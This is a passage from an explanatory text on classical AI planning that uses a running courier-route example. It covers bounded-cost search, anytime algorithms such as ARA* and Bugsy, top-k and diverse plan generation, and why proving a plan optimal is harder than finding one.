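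For the courier with C = 10, the expected cost is 2 above f at each stop, so the standard deviation is 1. This gives p = 0.84 at Y, where the expected cost is 9, and p = 0.49 at Z, where it is 10. At X, f is already 10, so p is 0. All three stops are one step from the goal, so the ratios are 1.2 for Y and 2.0 for Z, and the planner expands Y.

### Conflicting results on planning tasks

Fickert and colleagues tested these methods on the 180 tasks of the 2018 competition's cost-bounded track, with 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per task.

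| Method | Tasks solved, of 180 | Average expansions |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 45 | 1,930 |
| Potential search | 52 | 3,930 |
| Bounded-cost explicit estimation search | 60 | 2,100 |
| The same, with a 95% rule | 64 | 2,250 |
| Expected effort search | 66 | 1,770 |

The averages are geometric means over tasks that all the planners solved. The 95% rule puts a state in the preferred group only if p is at least 0.95. Greedy search discarded states whose path cost g exceeded the budget C, but otherwise ignored the budget. When it found a plan, it usually did so quickly, and in one domain it solved four tasks while the others solved two.

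The ranking was the same on 2,147 tasks from earlier competitions, where expected effort search solved 1,550, bounded-cost explicit estimation search 1,425, potential search 1,344 and greedy search 1,098. The budget for each task was the cost of the best known plan. For 1,218 tasks that plan was known to be optimal, so the planners had to find an optimal plan but didn't have to prove it optimal.

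An earlier paper, *Heuristics for Bounded-Cost Search* (Haslum, 2013), compared search algorithms on 392 tasks from the 2008 and 2011 competitions, with each budget set just below the cost of the second-best known plan. Greedy search solved 190 tasks, bounded-cost explicit estimation search solved 151, and potential search with an inadmissible estimate solved 128.

Haslum's greedy search used preferred operators and the specialized methods did not, but turning them off reduced the number of tasks it solved by only 15%, which would still leave about 160. He suspected that inaccurate estimates explained the difference. Explicit estimation search assumes that its corrected estimate is too high about as often as it is too low. When Haslum compared the estimated plan length at the start with the length of the plan found, errors in one direction outnumbered those in the other by at least ten to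 one in all but one domain.

The two greedy searches also differed. Haslum's ordered states by the estimated number of steps and used LM-cut to discard states that were over budget. The one in the 2021 tests ordered them by estimated cost, which is often a much worse guide. Every planner in those tests had preferred operators, but none ran a greedy search on steps for the planning tasks, so the results don't show whether expected effort search would beat Haslum's version.

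Haslum also tried to build the budget into the heuristic. The shortest plan within the budget may be completely different from the shortest plan overall, so even an exact count of steps can mislead the search. His planner first computes a short relaxed plan, as FF does. If this plan costs more than the remaining budget, C − g, the planner looks for a cheaper relaxed plan. If that plan also exceeds the remaining budget, the planner multiplies the estimate by a penalty. The best version solved 200 tasks, only 10 more than the ordinary step count did.

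### How the level of the budget changes the search

With a very large budget, C − g is nearly the same for every state, so potential search orders states by h, as greedy best-first search does. The two later methods resemble greedy search on steps to the goal, because almost every state seems likely to lead to an acceptable plan. The courier's planner already behaves greedily at C = 12, where it returns the most expensive of the three routes.

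As the budget approaches C*, fewer plans are acceptable and the search takes longer. In Stern and colleagues' tests on the 15-puzzle, potential search expanded these numbers of states on average:

| Budget as a multiple of C* | States expanded |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | 10,559 |
| 1.5 | 18,394 |
| 1.2 | 78,949 |
| 1.1 | 258,883 |
| 1.0 | 2,048,601 |

Allowing plans to cost up to 10% more than the optimum thus reduced the work by a factor of about eight. When C = C*, any plan the planner returns is optimal, but the planner may not have proved this. With C = 8, for example, a planner that expanded Z before Y would return the courier's best route without ruling out a plan of cost 7 through Y.

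If the budget C is below C*, the planner has to prove that no plan fits by expanding every state it can reach along a path on which f stays at or below C. All the methods therefore expand the same states, apart from repeats. This is easy when the budget is far too low. With C = 4, the courier's planner stops immediately because f at S is already 5. It expands one state with C = 6 and two with C = 7. In tests by Thayer and colleagues, the search was easy for very low budgets, hardest at about the optimal cost, and easy again for generous budgets.

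When all costs are whole numbers, a planner with a budget of C* − 1 must expand the same states that A* must expand before it returns an optimal plan.

A user whose budget is too low can also ask for a certificate, since Dold and colleagues define theirs for any cost bound B, not just for C*. Part of the certificate justifies discarding states. If reaching state s costs at least B − h(s), no plan through s can cost less than B. A certificate that the courier has no plan costing less than 8 uses B = 8, so the thresholds B − h(s) are 7 at X, 5 at Y and 2 at Z. Reaching these stops costs 9, 4 and 2, so the heuristic rules out X and Z, and the planner has to expand only Y.

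If the planner runs out of time before it finds a plan within the budget or proves that none exists, the user doesn't know whether the budget is too low or the search is too slow. Haslum's harder set of tasks had budgets just below the cost of the best known plan. The most successful version of greedy search solved 60 of the 286 tasks, and some of the others may have had no plan within the budget.

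## The case for improving a plan until time runs out

A courier has to leave as soon as a colleague has loaded the van, which may take two minutes or twenty. An optimal planner may not have a plan after two minutes. A greedy planner may have one after a second, but then it stops and leaves the remaining time unused. The courier would do better with a planner that finds a plan quickly and keeps trying to improve it until the van is loaded.

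### Unknown and known deadlines

Programs of this kind are called anytime algorithms, a term from Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy's *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988). Boddy later described them in *Anytime Problem Solving Using Dynamic Programming* as algorithms that "return some answer for any allocation of time". The user can interrupt the program at any moment and take the best answer so far, which improves as the program runs. A planner has no answer to return until it finds its first plan, so anytime planners usually begin with a fast, greedy search.

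A contract algorithm receives its deadline at the start and fits its search to the time available. If the user interrupts it early, it may have nothing to return. One example in Ruml's survey is deadline-aware search. Like A*, it takes the state with the lowest f off the list, but it sets the state aside if the goal seems too far away to reach in time. It judges this from the average number of expansions between generating a state and expanding it. If this delay is 50 expansions and the planner has 10 seconds left at 1,000 expansions per second, it can go about 10,000/50 = 200 steps deeper, so it sets aside any state estimated to be more than 200 steps from the goal. If the list empties before the deadline, it puts some of these states back.

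Running a contract algorithm repeatedly with longer and longer deadlines makes it interruptible. With runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes, an interruption just before the 15-minute mark leaves the user with the result of the 4-minute run. If the user had known the deadline, a single run could have lasted almost four times as long. If the user knows how likely each deadline is, dynamic programming can find the best sequence of runs, according to earlier work cited in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001).

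### Searching on after the first plan

Weighted A* normally stops at its first plan, but Hansen and Zhou let it continue in *Anytime Heuristic Search* (2007). Their anytime weighted A* still orders states by g + w·h. When it generates a goal, it records the plan as the incumbent, the best plan so far. It then discards every state whose f = g + h is at least the incumbent's cost, much as a bounded-cost planner discards states that exceed its cost bound. When no states remain, the incumbent is optimal.

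On the courier's task with stops X, Y and Z and w = 3, the search runs as follows.

| State expanded | Incumbent's cost | Lowest f on the list | Incumbent's cost / lowest f |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | None yet | 7 | |
| X | 12 | 7 | 1.71 |
| Y | 10 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Z | 8 | List empty | 1, proved optimal |

The lowest f on the list is a lower bound on C*, so the planner can report the last column as a guarantee at any time. When the incumbent costs 10, for example, the user already knows it costs at most 25% more than an optimal plan.

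The search expands four states, one more than A*. On eight tasks from planning competitions, with w = 2, Hansen and Zhou found that the extra expansions were never much more than 1%. The anytime search was faster than A* on six of the eight, because it doesn't store states that can't lead to a better plan than the incumbent. On one Depots task, A* stored 21 million states and took 368 seconds, while the anytime search stored 7.8 million and took 249 seconds.

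In that task, the anytime search found the optimal plan after 0.5% of its expansions and spent the rest proving it optimal. But in an elevator task, it found the optimal plan only after 98.6% of its expansions. A weight of 10 reduced this to 21.4%. In a task based on the card game FreeCell, even a weight of 5 made the search run out of memory before it found any plan. With a weight of 2, it had found the optimal plan and proved it optimal in 146 seconds. Hansen and Zhou concluded that choosing the weight inevitably takes some trial and error.

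### Lowering the weight

A planner can also start with a high weight and reduce it step by step. For the courier, weights of 3, 2 and 1 give plans of cost 12, 10 and 8. Three separate searches would need 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 expansions, some of them repeated, because all three searches expand S and the last two expand Y.

Anytime Repairing A\*, introduced in *ARA\** (Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun, 2003), avoids most of this repetition. When it lowers the weight, it keeps its open list and path costs, recalculates the priorities and continues from there. In the courier example, it expands S and X with w = 3, only Y with w = 2 and only Z with w = 1, for a total of four expansions.

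ARA* expands a state at most once per round. If it finds a lower-cost path to a state it has already expanded in that round, it puts the state on a waiting list and returns it to the open list when the next round begins. The plan's cost is still at most w times the optimum, because weighted A* with a consistent heuristic keeps that bound without repeat expansions. At the end of a round, the planner reports the smaller of w and the ratio of the plan's cost to the lowest f on the two lists. After the courier's round with w = 2, that ratio is 10/8, so the plan is guaranteed to cost at most 1.25 times the optimum.

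Likhachev and colleagues tested ARA* on a simulated robot arm with six joints and more than 3 billion states. With an initial weight of 3, it found a first plan in about 0.05 seconds, whereas A* ran out of memory. In a simpler setting, A* finished in 5.3 minutes. ARA* took 5.5 minutes to lower its weight from 3 to 1 in steps of 0.02, so producing the early plans added about 4% to the time.

ARA*'s advantage over other anytime methods was much larger when joints near the base cost more to move, which made the heuristic less accurate. ARA* could guarantee a plan within 4.5 times the optimal cost after 11.7 seconds. An early form of anytime weighted A* needed 8.8 minutes for the same guarantee, and a series of separate searches needed 27.4 minutes. After half an hour, ARA*'s plan had a cost of 200, compared with 223 for anytime weighted A* and 220 for the separate searches.

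A robot may also detect, while planning or driving, that its map is wrong. In *Anytime Search in Dynamic Graphs*, Likhachev, Ferguson and colleagues (2008) extended the method so that the planner can repair its plan when the map changes and then keep improving it. They tested the extended method on two physical robots.

### Why starting again can help

ARA* saves work by keeping its open list, but this can also hinder the search. *The Joy of Forgetting* (Richter, Thayer and Ruml, 2010) reports that, during the development of LAMA for the 2008 planning competition, a series of independent searches seemed to do better than one continued search.

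Their explanation is that after a search reaches a goal, the open list contains many states close to that goal, all with a low h. Even with a lower weight on h, the planner tends to expand these states before it returns to those near the start, so it improves the end of the plan first. If one of the first few actions was a mistake, the planner may not correct it for a long time.

Whenever restarting weighted A* finds a better plan, it empties the open list, lowers the weight and begins again at the initial state. For every state it has seen, it keeps the h-value and the best known path. In Richter and colleagues' planning tests, computing h accounted for 80% of the running time, so expanding a state again was quick.

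Their example is a Gripper task in which a two-armed robot has to move 42 balls. The first plan has 165 steps because the robot makes most trips with only one ball. ARA* and anytime weighted A* reduced this to 161 steps by changing the plan from step 145 onwards, and found nothing better in the remaining 29 minutes. The restarting search changed the first step and found the optimal plan of 125 steps in less than a second. It expanded about three times as many states as ARA* did to find its last plan.

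Across 1,096 tasks from past competitions, the restarting search found the best plan of any method in 65% of cases, and no other method did so in more than 51%. It was better than the other methods based on weighted A* in 40% of the domains and about equal in the rest. All the planners in these tests used the FF heuristic, which is often wrong in the same way throughout a region of the search space. In an artificial search tree with random h-values, restarting had no advantage over ARA* unless the heuristic was very accurate. Without consistent errors, the search looked at more states near the start even when it didn't restart.

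How quickly the weight should fall also depends on how much work a restart takes. ARA* did best with small steps, since each often improved the plan with little extra work, while the restarting search did better with fewer, larger steps. For the planning tasks, Richter and colleagues used weights of 5, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.

### LAMA's later searches

LAMA's design follows from the rules of the 2008 competition, which gave each planner 30 minutes per task and scored only the cost of its best plan. As Richter and Westphal describe it, LAMA proceeds like this once its greedy search has found a plan:

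- It starts again from the initial state with weighted A* and a high weight, and discards any path that already costs as much as the incumbent.
- Each time it finds a cheaper plan, it lowers the weight and starts again.
- It stops when time runs out or when no states remain.

Unlike ARA*, LAMA cannot report how far its best plan so far may be from optimal. Its heuristics can overestimate the remaining cost, so the lowest f-value on the open list is not a lower bound on C*. LAMA can still prove its last plan optimal by running out of states to expand, but it can discard a state only when the path to it already costs at least as much as the best plan found. On a large task, this leaves far more states to expand than pruning with an admissible heuristic would.

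Some later methods need no schedule of weights. An anytime version of explicit estimation search sets w to the cost of the best plan found so far divided by the lowest f, so w falls as the plan and the lower bound improve. For tasks with large local minima, Ruml suggests rectangle search, which starts with a narrow, shallow beam and repeatedly widens and deepens it.

### Deciding when to stop

A planner may have reason to stop improving a plan even without a deadline. If a robot stands still while it plans, every second of search delays the result, and Zilberstein (1994) notes in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* that deliberation itself degrades the robot's performance. The planner then needs a rule for deciding when another improvement is no longer worth the wait.

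Hansen and Zilberstein derive a rule for when to stop searching from a performance profile, a record of how quickly plans improved on earlier tasks. The planner can use the profile to estimate how likely another minute of search is to produce a better plan.

Suppose the courier has a plan of cost 12 and each minute of search costs 1. On similar earlier tasks, the planner found a plan of cost 8 within the first extra minute 10% of the time. When it didn't, it found one in the second minute 90% of the time. A planner that looked only one minute ahead would stop, because the expected saving of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 is less than the minute's cost of 1.

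Dynamic programming works backwards from the later decision. If the first minute brings nothing, the second is worth 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6. Searching for the first minute is therefore worth

0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2.6 − 1 = 1.74,

and the planner should continue. Checking the plan's quality can also take time, so Hansen and Zilberstein's method decides both when to stop and when to check. The rule is only as good as the profile, and a new domain may not behave like the old ones.

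### Counting search time as a cost

Ruml and Do (2007), in *Best-first Utility-guided Search*, built the trade-off into the search itself, so that the planner needs neither training data nor a separate stopping rule. The user states how much a unit of plan cost and a second of search are worth. Their algorithm, Bugsy, then expands the state with the lowest value of

(weight of cost) × f + (weight of time) × (estimated search time to a goal).

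Bugsy estimates the remaining search time by multiplying the number of steps left by the expansion delay and the time per expansion. It stops when a goal state has the lowest value, or when it estimates that continuing from even the best state would be worse than giving up.

Suppose each expansion counts as 1 unit of plan cost for the courier, and each remaining step takes one expansion. After expanding S, Bugsy gives X a value of 11, Y a value of 8 and Z a value of 9, so it expands Y and finds the plan of cost 10. Z's value is lower than 10, so Bugsy expands Z too and returns the plan of cost 8. With three expansions, the total is 8 + 3 = 11, compared with 10 + 2 = 12 if it had stopped at the plan through Y. If each expansion counts as 3 units instead, Z has a value of 11 and Bugsy returns the plan of cost 10. The total is then 10 + 6 = 16, compared with 8 + 9 = 17 if it had gone on to expand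 Z.

Burns, Ruml and Do (2013), in *Heuristic Search When Time Matters*, point out that when plan cost is the time needed to carry out the plan, setting the two weights equal minimizes the time from receiving a goal to achieving it.

Ruml reports a comparison on sequence alignment, the problem of lining up DNA or protein sequences so that similar parts match. Higher scores are better, and each successive time in the first column puts more weight on plan cost.

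| What the user values | Bugsy | ARA* | Anytime A* | Greedy | A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search time only | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 54 |
| 0.1 seconds | 99 | 97 | 98 | 96 | 54 |
| 0.5 seconds | 92 | 83 | 88 | 76 | 52 |
| 1 second | 80 | 68 | 79 | 54 | 51 |
| 5 seconds | 75 | 68 | 71 | 25 | 73 |
| 10 seconds | 78 | 75 | 74 | 25 | 78 |
| Plan cost only | 82 | 82 | 82 | 24 | 82 |

Bugsy had the best score in every row, sometimes tied with others. Its lead over ARA* was largest in the middle of the table, where both cost and time matter. One reason may be that an anytime planner spends time on intermediate plans that the user never carries out, while Bugsy can put all its effort into one. But its lead over anytime A* was often small, and the results come from a single domain.

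Bugsy is a maximizer, even though it often returns a plan that is not the lowest-cost one, because it tries to maximize a utility function that includes search time. In *Decentralized Monitoring of Distributed Anytime Algorithms*, Carlin and Zilberstein (2011) prefer to define bounded rationality this way, as optimization under limits on knowledge and computation. This is close to the account that Simon rejected in favor of aspiration levels, and for every state on its list, Bugsy makes the estimates he objected to. A courier with an aspiration level of 10 accepts the route through Y even if more search time would not reduce utility, whereas Bugsy would continue and find the route through Z.

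## The case for returning many good plans

A cost function usually leaves out something the user cares about, so a lower-cost plan is not always better for the user. The courier's cost function ignores the school next to stop Z, where children fill the street every afternoon. *Symbolic Top-k Planning* (Speck, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2020) argues that a planner should return several good plans and let the user choose, because some preferences are hard to model and conditions may change before anyone carries out the plan. A courier who sees both the route through Z, at a cost of 8, and the route through Y, at 10, may decide that avoiding the school is worth the extra 2.

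Another program can also choose among the plans. A robot's planner often works out a sequence of actions, such as opening a cupboard and taking out a cup, without checking whether the arm can reach them. *Extended Tree Search for Robot Task and Motion Planning* (2021) starts from the k lowest-cost sequences, so if the robot cannot find movements that carry out one of them, it has others to try.

### Three kinds of plan sets

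In top-k planning, the user asks for the k lowest-cost plans. No plan outside the set may cost less than a plan inside it, and if the task has fewer than k plans, the planner returns them all. Optimal planning is the special case where k = 1.

In top-quality planning, the user sets a cost limit and the planner returns every plan within it. Katz, Sohrabi and Udrea (2020), in *Top-Quality Planning*, define the limit as an absolute number, like the budget in bounded-cost search. In their tests, they set it to q × C*, with q between 1 and 1.2.

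Diverse planning is the task of finding a set of plans that differ from one another by some stated measure. The user may also limit the cost of each plan.

For the courier, k = 2 gives the routes through Z and Y, and so does q = 1.25, which sets the cost limit at 10. A diverse set of three contains all the routes. No two routes share an action, so a diverse set of two could be the two worst routes, through X and Y, unless the user also sets a cost limit of 10.

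The number of plans to request, k, is easy to choose but has little to do with their quality. If a task has one good plan and many terrible ones, a user who asks for ten gets nine terrible ones. If it has a million optimal plans, the user gets an arbitrary ten. A cost limit avoids both problems, but the user cannot predict how many plans the planner will return.

In theory, finding k plans can be much harder than finding one. Speck and colleagues studied how hard it is to decide whether a task has at least k plans of at most a given length. In general, this problem is PSPACE-complete both for one plan and for k plans, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. But if the length limit is polynomial in the size of the task, the problem is NP-complete for one plan and PP-hard for k plans. PP is a class of problems related to counting solutions, and researchers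 believe that its hardest problems are much harder than those in NP.

### K* search

K*, which Aljazzar and Leue published in 2011, alternates between using A* to explore the graph of states and using an algorithm by David Eppstein to list the paths through the explored part in order of cost.

The cheapest paths that A* has recorded form a tree. Any explored action outside the tree is a sidetrack. If a sidetrack leads from u to v at cost c, taking it instead of the tree's path to v raises the cost of the plan by

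δ(u, v) = g(u) + c − g(v).

The courier's tree contains the roads from S to the three stops and the road from Z to G, so g(G) is 8. The roads from Y and X to G are sidetracks. The road from Y has δ = 4 + 6 − 8 = 2, and the road from X has δ = 9 + 3 − 8 = 4. The other two plans therefore cost 8 + 2 = 10 and 8 + 4 = 12.

A longer plan can take several sidetracks, and its cost is C* plus the sum of their δ-values. This is because the cost of an action from u to v equals δ + g(v) − g(u), where δ is 0 for actions in the tree. When these costs are added along a plan, the g-values cancel, except for C* at the goal and 0 at the start. Eppstein's algorithm can therefore build plans from sorted sidetracks without searching the graph again. Once it has set up its data structures, each further plan takes constant time.

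K* can return a plan only when no undiscovered plan could have a lower cost, so it compares the plan's cost with the lowest f on A*'s open list. After A* finds the route through Z, only X is left on the list, with f = 10. The route through Y costs 10, so K* can return it without expanding X. For k = 3, K* must also expand X.

Early K* planners couldn't use inconsistent heuristics such as LM-cut, because finding a lower-cost path to an expanded state changes the δ-values. *On K∗ Search for Top-k Planning* (Lee, Katz and Sohrabi, 2023) solved this by rebuilding the sorted lists whenever such a path is found. K* also needs a single goal state, so planners add a zero-cost action that leads from every goal state to the same artificial one, which makes some heuristics less accurate. Lee and colleagues search the changed task but compute h on the original. With a heuristic based on Cartesian abstractions,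 this alone raised the number of tasks solved from 721 to 799.

### Forbidding the plans already found

Katz, Sohrabi and colleagues (2018), in *A Novel Iterative Approach to Top-k Planning*, turned top-k planning into a series of ordinary optimal planning tasks. Their planner finds an optimal plan, changes the task so that this plan is no longer a solution, and solves the changed task. It repeats this until it has k plans or proves that no others exist.

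The change must exclude one plan and keep all the others at the same cost. It adds a fact, "the courier is still following the old plan", which is true at the start and has to be false at the end. Suppose the old plan is the route through Z:

- The drive from S to Z leaves the fact true, and so does the drive from Z to G. A courier who takes both reaches G without meeting the goal condition.
- The drive from S to any other stop makes the fact false, and no action can make it true again.

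Other facts record how far the courier has followed the old plan, so that taking one of its actions at a different step counts as a departure from it. The optimal plan is now the route through Y. The planner forbids that too and finds the route through X. In the next round, it proves that there is no fourth plan.

This method works with any optimal planner and delivers the first plan early, but every round is a complete optimal search on a larger task. Katz and colleagues reduce the number of rounds by deriving new plans from old ones. Their planner reorders actions where the order doesn't matter and swaps interchangeable objects, such as two identical vans. In a Gripper task with four balls, reordering neighboring actions turns one plan into 16. Also swapping the balls and the robot's two arms gives every optimal plan after a single search.

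### Symbolic top-k search

Symbolic search handles whole sets of states at once and often finds several plans together, but ordinary symbolic planners report only one. Speck and colleagues built SymK, which later became part of the competition-winning portfolio Ragnarok, to return the others as well. Like other symbolic planners, SymK processes sets of states in order of cost, but it keeps states it has already reached, because a higher-cost path to the same state may belong to another plan.

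| Cost | States reached | Plan found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | |
| 2 | Z | |
| 4 | Y | |
| 8 | G | Through Z |
| 9 | X | |
| 10 | G | Through Y |
| 12 | G | Through X |

Whenever a set contains a goal state, SymK works backwards through the stored sets to reconstruct every plan that leads there. At cost 10, for example, the last road could be the one from Y or the one from Z, since both cost 6. The courier must have reached that stop at cost 4, and the set for cost 4 contains only Y, so the last road is the one from Y. The search proceeds the same way for any k, so a user can also stop it after seeing enough plans.

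### Which method solves the most tasks

Researchers have compared the three methods on tasks from past planning competitions, with 30 minutes per task. The tasks and memory limits differed between years, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Year | Tasks | k | Forbidding | Symbolic | K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,667 | 10,000 | 423 | | 452 |
| 2020 | 2,242 | 1 | 1,280 | 1,293 | |
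| 2020 | 2,242 | 10,000 | 503 | 1,232 | |
| 2023 | 1,827 | 1,000 | 633 | 892 | 921 |

Forbidding works well for small sets. In the 2018 tests by Katz and colleagues, it solved 927 tasks for k = 10, about twice as many as K*, and it continued to solve more than K* up to k = 4,320. K* solved about the same number of tasks for every k, because it either found all the plans almost at once or ran out of memory before finding any.

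The 2023 row is for Lee and colleagues' version of K* with LM-cut. It solved only 13 fewer tasks for k = 1,000 than for k = 1, so nearly all its failures at k = 1,000 were on tasks where it couldn't find even one optimal plan. SymK still did better in slightly more domains than K* did, which leaves the choice between them open. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) uses SymK, which it calls the state of the art, to build test data for goal recognition, in which a program infers an agent's goal from its actions. The data includes several plans for each goal, rather than only the plan that one planner happens to prefer.

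### Reorderings and loops

A long list of the lowest-cost plans can still offer little choice. Suppose the courier has to load ten parcels before leaving, each with a separate action. The actions don't affect one another, so the courier can perform them in any of 10! = 3,628,800 orders. In general, n independent actions turn one plan into n! plans of equal cost. If the courier asks for the million lowest-cost plans, they may all follow the same route and differ only in the order of loading.

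In their 2020 paper, Katz and colleagues describe a delivery task with four packages, three trucks and an airplane. The task has 6,602,112 optimal plans, each with 20 actions. They are all reorderings of just two plans, which differ in which of two identical trucks makes one of the trips. A top-k planner has to list all 6.6 million before it reaches a suboptimal plan.

Unordered top-quality planning treats two plans as the same if they use the same actions the same number of times, and returns at least one plan from each such group. The planner again forbids the plans it has found, but now it counts actions and ignores their order. A new plan is acceptable only if it uses some action more often than the forbidden plan did. This also excludes plans that use only some of the forbidden plan's actions, but those plans cost no more than the forbidden one, so the planner has already found them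 if it returns the shorter of two equal-cost plans first.

Katz and colleagues compared this method on 1,797 tasks with a top-k planner set to return a million plans. They counted a task as solved only if the planner proved that it had found every plan within the limit.

| Cost limit | Top-k planner | Unordered planner |
|---|---|---|
| C* | 282 | 398 |
| 1.05 × C* | 254 | 353 |
| 1.1 × C* | 199 | 292 |
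| 1.2 × C* | 124 | 209 |

The top-k planner produced the full million plans in 211 tasks, and in 210 of these every plan was optimal. But even the unordered planner solved only 12% of the tasks when plans could cost up to 20% more than the optimum.

Sometimes the order of actions matters to the user. In an example from *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022), a drone can visit two places in either order, and a user with unstated preferences may care which comes first. *Some Orders Are Important* (2024) therefore proposes a planner that keeps some orders distinct and ignores the rest.

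Loops are another source of useless plans. If the courier's roads ran both ways, driving to Z, back to the depot, to Z again and on to G would cost 2 + 2 + 2 + 6 = 12, as much as the route through X. When the actions in a loop have zero cost, the number of optimal plans is infinite. In some elevator tasks, passengers can get on and off at no cost. For one of these, SymK returned plans with 14 to 20,012 actions, all costing 42.

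Discarding plans with loops afterwards doesn't always work. In *Loopless Top-K Planning*, von Tschammer, Mattmüller and Speck (2022) point out that a planner that keeps producing longer versions of the same optimal plan never reaches the next one. Their version of SymK avoids loops while it reconstructs a plan, by never entering a state already on the path. On 2,262 tasks, it solved substantially more than a version that filtered out plans with loops afterwards. The gap was almost as large in domains without free actions, so most of the gain came from not generating plans with loops.

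*Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning* (2024) presents these variants together. They all use the same cost limit and differ only in which plans the planner may leave out.

### Measuring how different two plans are

Removing reorderings and loops still leaves plans that differ in some trivial way, so diverse planning measures the differences. Most measures give each pair of plans a similarity between 0 and 1 and define their distance as 1 minus the similarity. Katz and Sohrabi (2020), in *Reshaping Diverse Planning*, use three of them. In the bridge task, the courier can serve customer E first and then W, or W first and then E. The distance between these two plans depends on the measure:

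- Stability divides the number of actions the plans share by the number that appear in either. Both plans cross the bridge and drive from the junction to each customer, and each has one drive back that the other lacks. The similarity is 3/5, so the distance is 0.4.
- The state measure compares the facts that hold after each step. If these are the courier's position and the customers already served, the distance is about 0.54.
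- Uniqueness only checks whether the plans use the same actions, or whether one plan's actions include all of the other's. Neither is true here, so the distance is 1.

Scoring a whole set of plans also requires combining the distances between pairs. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2011) considers the smallest, the largest and the average distance. If two of three plans are identical and the third is completely different from both, the average is a fairly high 2/3, but the smallest distance is 0. The paper justifies diversity on the grounds that a user whose preferences are unknown is less likely to be indifferent between plans that differ more, so a varied set is more likely to contain one the user likes.

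These measures treat all actions alike, although a user may care a lot about one difference and not at all about another. According to *Multiple Plans are Better than One* (2020), Myers and Lee addressed this in 1999 by using a high-level description of the domain to guide how planners vary their plans. *Behaviour Planning* (2024) takes a similar approach, grouping plans into behaviors by chosen features and counting the behaviors in a set. For the courier, the features might be which customer comes first and whether the route passes a school. A set with three behaviors then counts as more diverse than a set with two, even if the distances between its plans add up to less.

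To produce diverse sets, Katz and Sohrabi combine plan forbidding with a fast satisficing planner. The program collects up to 1,000 plans, picks two that are far apart, and then repeatedly adds the plan that makes the set most diverse. It found sets of five plans for 1,143 of 1,276 tasks, compared with 615 for the best earlier planner. For sets of 1,000, the figures were 552 and 7. None of these planners guarantees a minimum distance between plans. When Katz and Sohrabi required a stability distance of at least 0.5 between every pair, their method solved 890 tasks for sets of five, compared with 652 for an older planner called LPG-d. For sets of 100, LPG-d solved more tasks, 433 to 213, because it searches for distant plans from the start instead of choosing from a collection. No planner yet finds the most diverse set possible, and the obvious method would have to generate every plan first.

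### Who has to choose

A user who receives 1,000 plans has to compare them, which may be the work they wanted the planner to do. When a program makes the choice, as in robotics or goal recognition, a large set is useful because the program can test every plan in it. Lee and colleagues list other applications of top-k planners, including designing machine-learning pipelines and generating scenarios for business risk management. The 2018 K* planner found the top 10,000 plans for 133 of 200 tasks from the risk management application, and no plans for the other 67.

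When people make the choice, software can shorten the list first. Katz and colleagues describe applications that request a very large number of plans, discard reorderings of the same plan, and group similar plans so the user can compare groups instead of single plans. A small, diverse set of plans serves the same purpose. But both methods need a measure of how plans differ, and whoever picks the measure has to guess what the user cares about. If the guess is wrong, the program may hide a difference that matters to the user, for instance by grouping a route past the school with an almost identical route that avoids it.

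A set of low-cost plans may also contain no good choice. If the routes through Y and Z both pass a school, a courier who asks for the two lowest-cost plans gets no route that avoids a school. A larger k would add the route through X, but unless the planner itself accounts for unlisted harms, the courier has to notice the problem before asking for more plans.

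## How much harder it is to prove a plan optimal than to find one

In Hansen and Zhou's Depots task, the planner spent nearly all of its search proving that a plan it had already found was optimal. A better planner might have finished the proof sooner. Complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size, can show when such work is unavoidable.

### The same worst case

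Complexity theorists usually study yes-or-no questions. For satisficing planning, they ask whether a task has a plan, and for optimal planning, whether it has a plan of cost at most K. A program that answers the second question can also find C*, the lowest cost of any plan, by trying different values of K.

Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that both questions are PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. A problem in PSPACE is complete if a program can translate every other problem in the class into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for one PSPACE-complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms for them all, and most researchers believe that none exists.

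Helmert and Röger give a short proof that adding a cost limit cannot make the question easier. A task with n facts has at most 2ⁿ states. If a plan visits a state twice, cutting out the loop leaves a valid plan that costs no more. A solvable task therefore has a plan with at most 2ⁿ − 1 actions. If the most expensive action costs c, this plan costs at most

K = c · (2ⁿ − 1).

A program that can decide whether a plan exists within a given limit can therefore decide whether any plan exists, by using this K as the limit. For the courier with stops X, Y and Z, n is 5 and c is 9, so K is 9 × 31 = 279. K is enormous for large tasks, but in binary it has only about n more digits than c, so translating one question into the other is quick.

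Deciding whether a plan exists within a given limit still takes only polynomial memory. A program can guess the plan one action at a time, storing only the current state and how much of the limit remains. Walter Savitch's theorem shows that a systematic search can replace the guesses and still use polynomial memory. Conversely, a planning task can simulate any computation that uses polynomial memory. The task's facts record the contents of the memory, its actions carry out the steps of the program, and its goal is the answer "yes".

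Worst-case complexity therefore does not separate satisficing from optimal planning. But it covers every possible planning task, including tasks that simulate a computer, and most users want to solve simpler ones.

### Domains where only the optimum is hard

Malte Helmert's *On the Complexity of Planning in Transportation Domains*, first published in 2001, examines, one domain at a time, how hard it is to find any plan and how hard it is to find a shortest one. In many domains, a program can find a plan in polynomial time, but deciding whether a plan of a given length exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

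Logistics, a delivery domain, is an example even with a single van. Suppose the van can hold any number of parcels and drive directly between any two places. The planner can then find a plan by delivering the parcels one at a time. For each parcel, the van drives to it, loads it, drives to its destination and unloads it, which takes at most four actions.

A shortest plan has to combine these trips. Suppose the depot has four parcels, one each for places A, B, C and D. Five more have to go from A to B, B to C, C to A, C to D and D to B. Loading and unloading nine parcels takes 18 actions, and the van has to drive to each of the four places at least once, so any plan needs at least 22 actions.

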